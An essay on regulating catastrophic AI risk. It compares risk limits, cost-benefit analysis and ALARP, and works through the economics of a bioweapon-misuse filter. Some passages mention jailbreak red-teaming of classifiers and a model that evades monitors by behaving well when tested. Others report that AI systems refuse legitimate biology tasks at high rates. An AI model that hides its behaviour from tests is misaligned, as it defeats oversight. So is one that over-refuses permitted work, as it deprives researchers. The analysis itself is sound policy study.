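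OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lower scores mean better predictions. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives log-scale scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8.

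Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects to relying on this one. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the score reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

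| Model | Text-prediction score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Each company also calculates its score on its own text, so a shared limit would need a common test.

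Companies could evade such a limit too. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan warns that a developer could change its training to worsen the model's score without making the model less capable. A limit on the first stage would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may make misaligned behaviour more likely. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

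A limit on the computing power spent on making AI more capable has a similar problem. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their research to avoid the limit. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

### Objections to fixed limits

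A fixed risk limit needs a justification, but regulators have mostly copied their limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances was 100,000 times as high as a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels. If these limits expressed a basic right to safety, it would be hard to explain why that right was so much weaker in one case than in the other.

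Maritime regulators used aviation to estimate how much benefit to society should accompany each expected death, with company revenue as a proxy for the benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. Benefits therefore helped to set the limit. Someone who defends fixed limits can accept this and still refuse to reconsider the limit in each case. Similarly, a government may consider journey times when it sets a speed limit, but drivers must still obey the limit when they are in a hurry.

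Fixed limits can also require absurd spending when a system is only slightly over the limit. Suppose a system is 10% above Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Bringing it down to the limit would cut the annual probability by 1 in 100 million. If the event would kill 1,000 people, that reduction is worth £20 a year at £2 million a life, yet the developer might have to spend billions on it or withdraw the system. If the event would kill everyone, the same reduction is worth £160 million a year. Ignoring cost is therefore much easier to defend for extinction than for a disaster that kills a thousand people.

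Precaution can also forbid both action and inaction. Releasing a powerful AI model might lead to catastrophe, but withholding it might leave the world without a defence against a pandemic, or let a less careful developer take the lead. If both options could end in extinction, maximin doesn't favour either, and a rule against every catastrophic risk prohibits both. Regulators then have to compare probabilities, and they can't assume that waiting is safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, for example, models a case in which a pause that comes too late increases the danger.

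A limit on the risk that one company adds avoids this deadlock, because the company can always comply by withholding its model. But the amount of added risk depends on the baseline used to measure it. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies can count the models they expect from competitors as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Finally, a fixed limit gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. A company just above the limit can avoid paying for a safeguard, or giving up a product, by lowering its estimate slightly. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate between separate assessors. For a biological attack, one might judge whether the attackers could form a plan, another whether they could acquire the material, and so on up to the weapon's release. None of them would know how much their answer affected the total.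 But if five assessors each underestimated the probability of their step by a third, the combined probability would still be more than seven times too low.

Outsiders with access to the company's evidence could check for such errors. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Regulators could also make their own estimates, if they had the necessary expertise.

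### Combining a limit with gross disproportion

A risk limit can stop a dangerous activity, and a gross disproportion test can require further safety improvements once the risk is below that limit. British regulators use both, and Koessler and colleagues report that many other industries have a similar arrangement.

For an AI system, a regulator might set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the annual chance of a £100 billion disaster and apply a disproportion factor of 10 below it. Suppose the system starts with a chance of 3 in 10,000, and the developer considers three measures in turn:

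| Measure | Annual chance, per 10,000 | Expected benefit a year | Cost a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger misuse filters | 3 to 0.8 | £22 million | £400 million | Required to get below the limit |
| Closer monitoring | 0.8 to 0.2 | £6 million | £30 million | Required, at 5 times the benefit |
| A second monitoring system | 0.2 to 0.1 | £1 million | £40 million | Not required, at 40 times the benefit |

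The filters cost about 18 times their benefit, so the developer could have refused them if gross disproportion were the only test. The fixed limit requires it to install them, reduce the risk another way, or withhold the system. If the limit were the only rule, the developer could have installed the filters and skipped the closer monitoring.

Combining a fixed limit with gross disproportion still depends on risk estimates. Errors in those estimates matter most near the limit, where they can determine whether the system goes on sale. Below that, they usually affect how much the developer spends. A regulator that didn't trust the estimates could use a capability threshold as the upper limit instead. A model with a certain dangerous ability would then need specified safeguards whatever they cost, and the gross disproportion test would determine how much more the developer had to do.

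## One AI safeguard judged by all four rules

Take a developer whose new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can run a filter alongside the model that checks each exchange and blocks help of that kind. The inputs below are illustrative:

- The filter costs $200 million a year.
- Without it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that the model makes possible. Attacks that would happen anyway don't count.
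- The attack would kill 10,000 people.
- The filter halves the chance of an attack, to 1 in 2,000.
- Preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use.
- The company can lose at most $20 billion, because it would then be bankrupt.

Published figures offer some check on the cost. Where real probabilities could come from is a separate and harder question.

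### The four results

The attack would kill 10,000 people, which is $100 billion of harm at $10 million per death. The filter lowers the attack's annual probability by 1 in 2,000, so the expected benefit, B, is $50 million a year. Under CBA the developer would leave the filter out, because it costs $200 million a year, $150 million more than the expected benefit. The filter prevents five expected deaths a year at a cost of $40 million each.

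The cost is 4 times the benefit. With a disproportion factor (DF) of 10, the developer has to install the filter, and would have to even if it cost $500 million. With a DF of 3, it can refuse, because it has to spend at most $150 million. HSE's starting points for the public are 10 for high risks and 2 for low ones, so the factor depends on whether this risk counts as high. Ten expected deaths a year among eight billion people is an annual risk of 1 in 800 million for each person, far below the 1 in a million that British nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable. But an event that kills 10,000 people at once is a very large societal risk, which favours the higher factor.

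Even at a DF of 3, the developer would struggle to justify refusing the filter. It costs only a third more than the $150 million limit, well within HSE's factor of three for uncertain inputs. To allow for that uncertainty, the developer would need to show that the filter cost more than $450 million.

For the company itself, the filter avoids an expected loss of 1/2,000 × $20 billion, or $10 million a year. Counting only that benefit, its return on investment is −95%. To break even, the filter would have to bring in another $190 million from sources such as cheaper insurance or extra customers. Even if the company were liable for the full $100 billion and could pay it, the avoided loss would rise only to $50 million, a quarter of the filter's cost.

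Finally, suppose a regulator limits the annual chance of such an attack to 1 in 10,000. With the filter, the chance is still five times the limit, so the developer can't release the model until other safeguards remove at least 80% of the remaining risk. This limit is a hundred times looser than the loosest one in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and holds the others fixed. The ROI column shows the other gains the company would need for the filter to pay for itself.

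| Input changed | B a year | C ÷ B | ROI: other gains needed | CBA | Gross disproportion | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 4 | $190 million | Reject | Required at a DF of 10, not at 3 | No release |
| Attack kills 1 million | $5 billion | 0.04 | $190 million | Adopt | Required at both | No release |
| Filter removes 5% of the risk | $5 million | 40 | $199 million | Reject | Not required | No release |
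| Filter removes 95% of the risk | $95 million | 2.1 | $181 million | Reject | Required at both | Release with the filter |
| Annual chance is 1 in 100 | $500 million | 0.4 | $100 million | Adopt | Required at both | No release |
| Annual chance is 1 in 20,000 | $2.5 million | 80 | $199.5 million | Reject | Not required | Release without the filter |
| Filter costs $40 million | $50 million | 0.8 | $30 million | Adopt | Required at both | No release |
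| A life is worth $2 million | $10 million | 20 | $190 million | Reject | Not required | No release |

If the attack would kill a million people, the benefit to society is a hundred times larger, but the company's avoided loss stays the same because it has only $20 billion to lose in either case. Full liability would now make a difference, because a company that could pay for all the harm would avoid an expected loss of $5 billion a year and would buy the filter for purely financial reasons. The result under the limit is the same as before because the limit applies to the chance of an attack. A regulator who cared about the size of attacks would have to set a stricter limit for larger ones.

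A filter that removes only 5% of the risk costs 40 times its benefit. This is four times the highest factor in the example, so the developer could still justify refusing the filter if the inputs were wrong by a factor of three, the error HSE allows for.

At 95% the filter still fails the CBA test, but it brings the risk down to 1 in 20,000, which allows release under the limit. Because the limit rules out selling the model without a filter, the company now compares selling it with one to not selling it at all, and the income from the model counts towards the filter's return. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day. If a new model brought in a tenth of that, its sales would cover the filter's yearly cost in eleven days.

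Anthropic made roughly this kind of choice with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A crude filter that lets a company sell its model weeks or months sooner can easily have a positive return, even if it doesn't reduce the company's liability.

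The last row of the table shows the risk of mixing figures from two countries. British factors are used with British values for a life, which are much lower than American ones. If a life is valued at $2 million, the developer could refuse the filter at either factor. The gross disproportion test in the main example is therefore considerably stricter than the one British companies face.

### Break-even probabilities

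Gross disproportion has a break-even probability just as CBA does. Call the harm in money H and the fall in annual probability Δp, so that B = Δp × H. Under CBA, the filter is worth adopting if

Δp × H > C, or Δp > C / H

which here is $200 million / $100 billion, or 1 in 500. Under gross disproportion, the developer may refuse the filter only if

C > DF × Δp × H, or Δp < C / (DF × H)

which is 1 in 5,000 at a DF of 10 and 1 in 1,500 at a DF of 3. Dividing one break-even probability by the other gives

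(C / H) ÷ (C / (DF × H)) = DF

Since C and H cancel out, the two always differ by exactly the disproportion factor, whatever the measure costs and however large the disaster.

The filter reduces the risk by 1 in 2,000. That is more than the 1 in 5,000 threshold for a DF of 10, under which the developer must adopt it, but less than the 1 in 1,500 threshold for a DF of 3, under which the developer may refuse it. Even a perfect filter could not meet the CBA threshold of 1 in 500, because the whole risk is only 1 in 1,000.

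If the filter brings no other gains, the company's own break-even probability is the filter's cost divided by the most the company can lose, or 1 in 100.

| Deaths in the attack | ROI, no other gains | CBA | Gross disproportion, DF of 3 | Gross disproportion, DF of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

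A risk limit has no such break-even point because it doesn't depend on cost. The required reduction is the original risk minus the limit, or 9 in 10,000.

Given these thresholds, experts can disagree about the filter's effect without changing the decision. If the attack would kill a million people, one expert might think the filter lowers its annual chance by 1 in 1,000 and another by 1 in 40,000, but both should adopt the filter under either CBA or gross disproportion. The choice between those two rules matters only when the reduction is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500,000. But raising the death toll from 10,000 to a million moves every threshold except the company's by a factor of 100. A regulator who used CBA and took the larger attack seriously would therefore require more safety than one who used a DF of 10 and considered only the smaller attack.

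### What deployed filters cost to run

AI companies publish the cost of their filters as a percentage of computing, so turning it into dollars takes some guesswork. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that rate. This includes spending on things other than serving customers. If about half of it went on serving customers, the base would be roughly $20 billion a year, and the published percentages would translate as follows:

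| Published overhead | Cost a year | C ÷ B with 10,000 deaths | C ÷ B with 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% (Anthropic's filter of 2025) | $4.7 billion | 95 | 0.95 |
| Close to 5% (some Anthropic models, January 2026) | $1 billion | 20 | 0.2 |
| Roughly 1% (Anthropic's newer design, January 2026) | $200 million | 4 | 0.04 |

The example's $200 million matches the cheapest published design, applied to a very large developer. The middle figure comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the filters reduce the company's margins. At 5%, the developer in the main example could refuse the filter even with a disproportion factor of 10. But if the attack would kill a million people, even the 2025 version narrowly passes a cost-benefit analysis.

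Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how the computing overhead fell. Their first change raised it by half, because a larger program now read each answer together with the question. By their ratios, this would have taken the overhead from about 24% to 36%. They then had a small program check all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to a larger one. Together with more efficient software, this cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4, to under 7%. Finally, they replaced the small program with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. This cut the overhead by a further factor of eight, to roughly 1%.

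Google DeepMind studied a similar arrangement for its Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The extra computing cost depends on how much traffic the probe passes to the more expensive model, so a developer can choose the cost within a wide range. Under HSE's rules on costs, a developer couldn't justify refusing a filter by citing the cost of the 2025 design.

A safeguard's dollar cost can rise even if its percentage cost falls. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), and more than that in the third quarter alone. At that pace, the dollar cost of a 1% filter doubles within months. The harm from a single attack doesn't grow with the number of customers, although the number of people who might attempt one could.

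The percentages also leave out the cost of staff and testing, but this may be small by comparison. Testers for Cunningham and colleagues spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the filters, which would cost about $340,000 at $200 an hour.

### What refusals cost

Refusing harmless questions can cost society more than the computing needed to run the filter. Suppose a developer handles 100 million requests a day and each wrongful refusal costs the user $10 in lost time. At the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic reports for its newer design, refusals would cost users about $180 million a year, nearly as much as running the filter. At the 0.38% that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives for the earlier filter, they would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

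Under ALARP, unlike under CBA, these losses would count only if they reduced the developer's sales. There is some sign of this. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The average also hides who gets refused. Biology is a small part of all traffic, so a filter could refuse 0.05% of harmless requests and still be a serious obstacle to biologists. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published biology research. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks, depending on the model and the software around it, and most refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's tasks, and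 the model itself declined only another 4%. Many of the tasks contained words such as "pathogen", so refusal rates for ordinary biology questions are probably lower.

Nor does a higher refusal rate always buy much safety. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares how models respond to records of toxins and of harmless sequences:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless records refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
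| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless records as Opus 4.8, and the difference in how many toxins they refused is small enough to be due to chance. Although these are different models, a developer choosing between two settings of one filter with similar results would have little reason to pick the stricter one.

Some refusals may prevent almost no harm. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about saponin, which laboratories use to break open human cells in patient samples so they can find microbial DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Every other model answered, including models that anyone can download, and one of those answers cost five cents. This is only one question, but where a downloadable model answers just as well, a refusal delays the researcher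 and barely slows an attacker.

Anthropic's August 2026 update cut the number of Fable 5 biology questions sent to a less capable model by about 85%. But Anthropic says Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and the company plans to give vetted researchers wider access.

That remaining restriction could matter more than anything else in the CBA. In the main example, the filter prevents five expected deaths a year. If it also caused five deaths a year by slowing medical research, it would save no lives on balance, even if it were free to run. If the attack would kill a million people, the filter prevents 500 expected deaths a year, and slower research would have to cause a hundred times as many deaths to cancel that benefit. Vetted access for researchers can keep most of the filter's benefit while removing what may be its largest drawback.

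A British-style regulator might never reach these calculations if filters already count as relevant good practice. All four AI companies that Wintermute and colleagues tested run some kind of filter, but Amodei says not every company uses one against biological weapons. Companies also disagree about how strict a filter should be, with refusal rates ranging from 7% to 74%. A regulator could reasonably treat having a filter as good practice, and would then need the disproportion test to decide how much more a developer should spend on improving it.

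## Whether catastrophic AI risk can be estimated well enough to apply the rules

In the filter example, raising the annual chance of an attack tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, is enough for the filter to pass a cost-benefit analysis. Forecasters' estimates of biological risk differ by much more than a factor of ten. All four rules need some estimate of risk, so a critic can object to any of them that the inputs are guesses. But a bad guess leads to different kinds of mistakes under different rules.

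Suppose the developer estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 and follows each rule correctly, but the true chance is ten times higher or lower. For society, the results are:

| Rule | Decision | True risk ten times higher | True risk ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROI | No filter | Loses $300 million a year | No loss |
| CBA | No filter | Loses $300 million a year | No loss |
| Gross disproportion, DF of 10 | Filter | No loss | Wastes $195 million a year |
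| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | No release | Avoids an even larger breach | Loses a model that meets the limit |

Installing a useless filter wastes at most its cost, $200 million a year, but the harm from leaving out a useful one has no such limit. When risk estimates are poor, this difference favours adopting measures that cost little relative to the possible harm. The argument is weaker for withholding a model, which can deprive the public of large benefits. It also weakens as measures add up. Fifty such filters would cost $10 billion a year, enough to prevent 1,000 deaths elsewhere at $10 million each.

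### What experts and forecasters estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. Over three rounds, the experts saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 95% interval is narrow, from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it describes uncertainty about the group's average, not how much the experts disagreed or how far they could all be from the truth.

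The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked its expert panel about something much worse, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the medians from May and June 2026:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
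| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Different definitions could explain much of the gap between 21.5% and 1%. A cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. A regulator who took the probability from the first survey and the death toll from the second would greatly overstate the expected harm.

Even with a shared definition, some estimates differ greatly. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. That record doesn't establish that their estimate is better, because superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 shorter-term questions from a 2022 tournament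 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

CBA can still use such forecasts by averaging them, weighted by how likely each group is to be right. Someone who gives the concerned group only a 1 in 10 chance of being right should put the risk at about 2.1%, which is 18 times the sceptics' figure. A few high estimates can also raise the mean well above the median. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. CBA should use the mean, because the high estimates can account for most of the expected loss.

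But the mean depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for an audience at Harvard that answered a slightly different version of the question. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys have selection problems too, and that rewording a question can change the answers substantially.

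### Models of AI-assisted attacks

A quantitative risk model splits a disaster into parts that experts can estimate separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of cyberattacks. Each one calculates

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

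They began with estimates for attackers who used little or no AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve progressively harder test problems. The experts gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence in the range, a format that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends to reduce overconfidence. Finally, a computer recalculated the damage many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

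Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of their nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because collecting fifty estimates from each expert took so long. For the others, they had an AI play five different specialists. In seven of the nine models, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage. Where the two methods could be compared, the humans predicted much larger increases than the AI did, in places more than ten times as large. The average of the humans' distribution was also above its middle half, so a few very bad possibilities accounted for much of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

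Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If each of the four is three times too low, the product is 81 times too low. The errors are quite likely to be in the same direction, because an AI that writes better malware may also be better at choosing victims. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current models still assume that their inputs are independent. Accounting for the relationship between every pair of inputs is laborious, since ten inputs make 45 pairs.

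Models of biological risk have fewer past attacks to draw on. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement. It considers AI that helps people with science degrees plan attacks and raises the share of them who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and if that number were wrong by a factor of ten, the estimates of annual deaths and dollar losses would be too.

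The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But according to the paper, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so anyone planning around the 0.3% figure would have relied on an assumption that was already false.

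### Total risk and the effect of one measure

The expected benefit of a safeguard can be written as

B = total risk × share of the risk removed × harm

In the filter example, the expected benefit is 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $100 billion, or $50 million. People who disagree greatly about the total risk may still agree about the share of it the filter would remove, because a developer can measure that share by testing the filter.

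If two filters protect against the same attack, one that removes 60% of the risk for $100 million is better than one that removes 50% for $200 million, however large the total risk is. But the developer does need to estimate the total risk to decide whether either filter is worth buying.

Applying a risk limit requires an estimate of the total risk from the start. Like Koessler and colleagues, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* to use a risk model to work out how strong the safeguards must be. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the risk without safeguards is estimated at 1 in 1,000, the safeguards must block 90% of the risk. If the risk without safeguards is really 1 in 100, those same safeguards leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

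Surveys provide little evidence about the effects of individual safeguards. In one Forecasting Research Institute scenario, where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, the median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic is 1.25%. It falls to 0.4% if AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. That cut of about two-thirds combines the effects of measures in two industries. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated that "pragmatic" mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. The survey described those mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

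Murray and colleagues' risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, so the models don't estimate the benefit of a filter. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting past the safeguards, which a developer could estimate by testing. Even that chance is hard to test for loss of control, because a model able to evade its monitors might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

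### When the expected loss is infinite

Extreme outcomes can cause a deeper problem for CBA. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem, which gives conditions under which the expected loss has no finite value. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An expected loss is the sum of every possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds $10 million. If the list never ends, the sum is infinite.
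2. If each tenfold larger loss is instead 100 times less likely, the possibilities add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on. The total is then about $11 million. Everything depends on how fast the probabilities fall. When they fall slowly, the distribution has a "fat tail".
3. An economy can't lose more money than it has, so Weitzman considers welfare instead. A dollar matters more to poorer people. On one common assumption, it is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth. This value has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
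4. With few observations of extreme events, nobody knows how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for that uncertainty makes the tail fatter, and no finite amount of data removes the problem completely.
5. Suppose consumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth, and each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely. The possibilities then add 0.1, 1, 10 and so on to the expected value of one extra dollar in the future. The sum is infinite, so CBA would put no limit on what people should sacrifice today to secure that dollar.

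William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in a 2011 article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, that this result holds only in the special case where the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to very low consumption, and society cannot learn and act in time. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin, but people don't behave that way.

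If extinction has a finite cost, the expected loss is finite too. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would cost $80,000 trillion. But the estimate may still be unreliable, because it depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. In the first step above, where each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely, extending the list of losses from $1 trillion to $100,000 trillion raises the expected loss from $40 million to $90 million. If each is five times less likely, the same extension raises it from $150 million to $5.1 billion. Nobody has measured which pattern AI disasters follow.

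Nordhaus's point about learning is also less reassuring for AI. Societies have decades to respond to a warming climate, but an engineered pandemic or a loss of control might leave very little time. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about this, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

### ALARP and unlimited harm

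*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that ALARP eases the problem of seemingly infinite severity. But ALARP multiplies the benefit of a safety measure by a disproportion factor, which leaves an infinite benefit infinite and an unknown benefit unknown.

ALARP's procedure is more useful than its arithmetic. Suppose a developer is considering two measures: a misuse filter that its competitors already run, and a rule that nobody may use the model outside one sealed building. It can't calculate the safety benefit, B, of either. The burden of proof still favours adopting the filter, and so does good practice if the regulator accepts that good practice includes such filters.

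But the burden of proof applies to the sealed building as well, so the developer can't use it to decide where to stop. Developers in an established industry can usually rely on good practice for that, but frontier AI has little of it yet, so an inspector would have to decide. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends that developers keep a log of hazards and how they dealt with each one, from before training until they retire the system. Others could then at least use the log to check the inspector's judgement.

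### An attempt to calculate ALARP

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) gives a full calculation for a case with good data. Three of the five authors have posts at HSE. The example is an image-recognition model that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. An engineering company must choose between relying on the model, relying on a human inspector, and using a hybrid in which the inspector checks any weld the model flags for one of two serious defects.

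The study used the model's mistakes on 246 X-rays to estimate how often it would miss each defect, then added up the costs of inspection, repairs and failures. For a sound weld, the inspector costs £350 and the hybrid about £44 on average. For a cracked weld, the inspector costs £1,350 including the repair, and the hybrid £3,441, because the model sometimes misses the crack. If cracks are the only defect, the hybrid is cheaper overall when more than 87.2% of welds are sound.

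Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate that further testing of the model on 100 X-rays of welds with one type of defect is worth up to £5,107. They say the risk is ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth, which is a cost-benefit test with a DF of 1. With a DF of 3, the company might have to spend up to three times as much, but only for the part of the gain that is a safety benefit. Their calculation combines repair bills with the cost of failures, whereas HSE would subtract savings on repairs from the cost of the measure.

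An AI developer could use the same method to measure how often a filter misses dangerous requests, since experts can label a set of test requests in advance. But it couldn't complete the rest of the calculation the same way. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that a failed weld costs about £100,000 on average and that very large losses are rare, whereas the size of the loss from an AI catastrophe is one of the main things in dispute.

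### The British sensitivity rule applied to AI

HSE won't accept that a measure costs too much if plausible errors in the inputs could reverse the result. If the benefit could be k times higher than estimated, the developer has to show that

C > DF × k × B

The filter's estimated benefit, B, is $50 million a year. With a DF of 10 and HSE's usual k of 3, its cost would be grossly disproportionate only above $1.5 billion a year. If k is 1,000, that threshold rises to $500 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion, so a company of that size could withdraw every product it sells and still lose less revenue in a year than the threshold. With k at 1,000, the developer could refuse the $200 million filter only if its best estimate of the benefit were below $20,000 a year, so the test would rule out only measures that do almost nothing.

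A thousandfold range of estimates doesn't necessarily mean a k of 1,000, however, because the rule depends only on how much higher the benefit could be. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. But the median was 0.3%, so the top of that range was only 3.3 times the median. Most of the disagreement was about how much lower the risk might be, which doesn't help a developer who wants to refuse a safeguard.

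A k of 3 would still be too low for the whole calculation, because a quarter of the forecasters gave answers of 1% or more and other inputs are uncertain too. If the chance of an attack and the number of deaths could each be 3.3 times higher, and the filter could at best stop every attack instead of half, the benefit could be about 22 times higher. The threshold would then be about $11 billion a year. No filter costs that much, but withholding a company's main model for a year might. On these figures, the sensitivity rule would require the filter, but whether it would require withholding the model would be debatable.

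### Deciding with less precise numbers

A break-even calculation can make use of forecasts that disagree. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $1 billion a year and removes two-thirds of the risk of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. It passes a CBA if the annual chance of the outbreak is above 0.15%. Parry and colleagues' forecasts give these results:

| Forecast | Annual chance | B a year | CBA | DF of 3 |
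|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | $33 million | Reject | Not required |
| Most accurate forecasters, after new evidence | 0.10% | $670 million | Reject | Required |
| Median, after new evidence | 0.2% | $1.3 billion | Adopt | Required |
| Median | 0.3% | $2 billion | Adopt | Required |
| Upper quartile | 1% | $6.7 billion | Adopt | Required |

The two-thirds figure is a generous assumption, since AI safeguards would do little about laboratory accidents. But the table shows that a regulator could ignore much of the disagreement between forecasters. Estimates of 0.2% and 1% support the same decision, although they differ by a factor of five.

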